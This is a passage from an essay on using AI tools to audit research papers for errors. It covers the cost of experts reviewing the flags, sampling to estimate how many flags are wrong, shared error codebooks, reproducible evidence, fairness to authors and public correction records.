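The work of an audit increasingly falls on the people who review its flags. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026), a study of checkers for research on public policy, estimates that the lowest price of finding half of the errors in its test fell about 90-fold in a year, but expert time has not become cheaper. If each of the 872 astrophysics flags took half an hour to review, the full list would take an astrophysicist 436 hours. Durrett complains that people are already spending their time correcting the model.

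Reviewing a random sample of 100 of the 872 flags would take only 50 hours at the same pace. If half of those proved wrong, the share of wrong flags in the full list would probably be between 40% and 60%. The sample has to come from all the flags behind the headline figure, unlike the one that Bianchi and colleagues reviewed.

Reviewers also need a shared definition of an error, or their verdicts will reflect how strict each reviewer is. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott wrote a codebook that classifies research errors, and they numbered its versions so that results from different ones don't get mixed up. A codebook can't settle every question, and the slides *Auditing Optimization Papers with Agentic AI* recommend that an audit show experts what it finds and leave them to judge severity, significance and standards of evidence. On that view, the astrophysics audit could have listed the calibrations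 that the 2015 paper used and left astronomers to decide whether mixing them mattered.

Each flag should come with enough evidence for someone else to repeat the check, such as a counterexample, a recalculation or the line of code that contradicts the text. Providing that evidence can conflict with fairness to authors. Bianchi and colleagues paraphrase the errors they print and replace the dataset's name, which spares the authors embarrassment over a minor slip but stops readers from looking up the original. Handmer's list names the papers, so Torrey could check it, but it also puts the word "error" beside people's work before anyone in their field has agreed.

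Giving authors a chance to reply before publication would reduce that harm. They often know things that the paper leaves out, such as which run a number came from. They can also clear up misreadings, like the confusion in the SPOT tests between an acid's concentration before and after mixing. Authors have an interest in rejecting flags, so someone independent should decide disputed cases. Some authors will readily accept a flag, as Castillo-Ramirez did with his own proof.

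Castillo-Ramirez would like each paper to have a public record listing the mistakes people have reported and whether anyone has confirmed or fixed them. He writes that journals rarely publish corrections and that many known mistakes never appear in writing. He also suggests that journals run an AI check when a paper is submitted and have referees examine any concrete objections while the authors can still correct the text.
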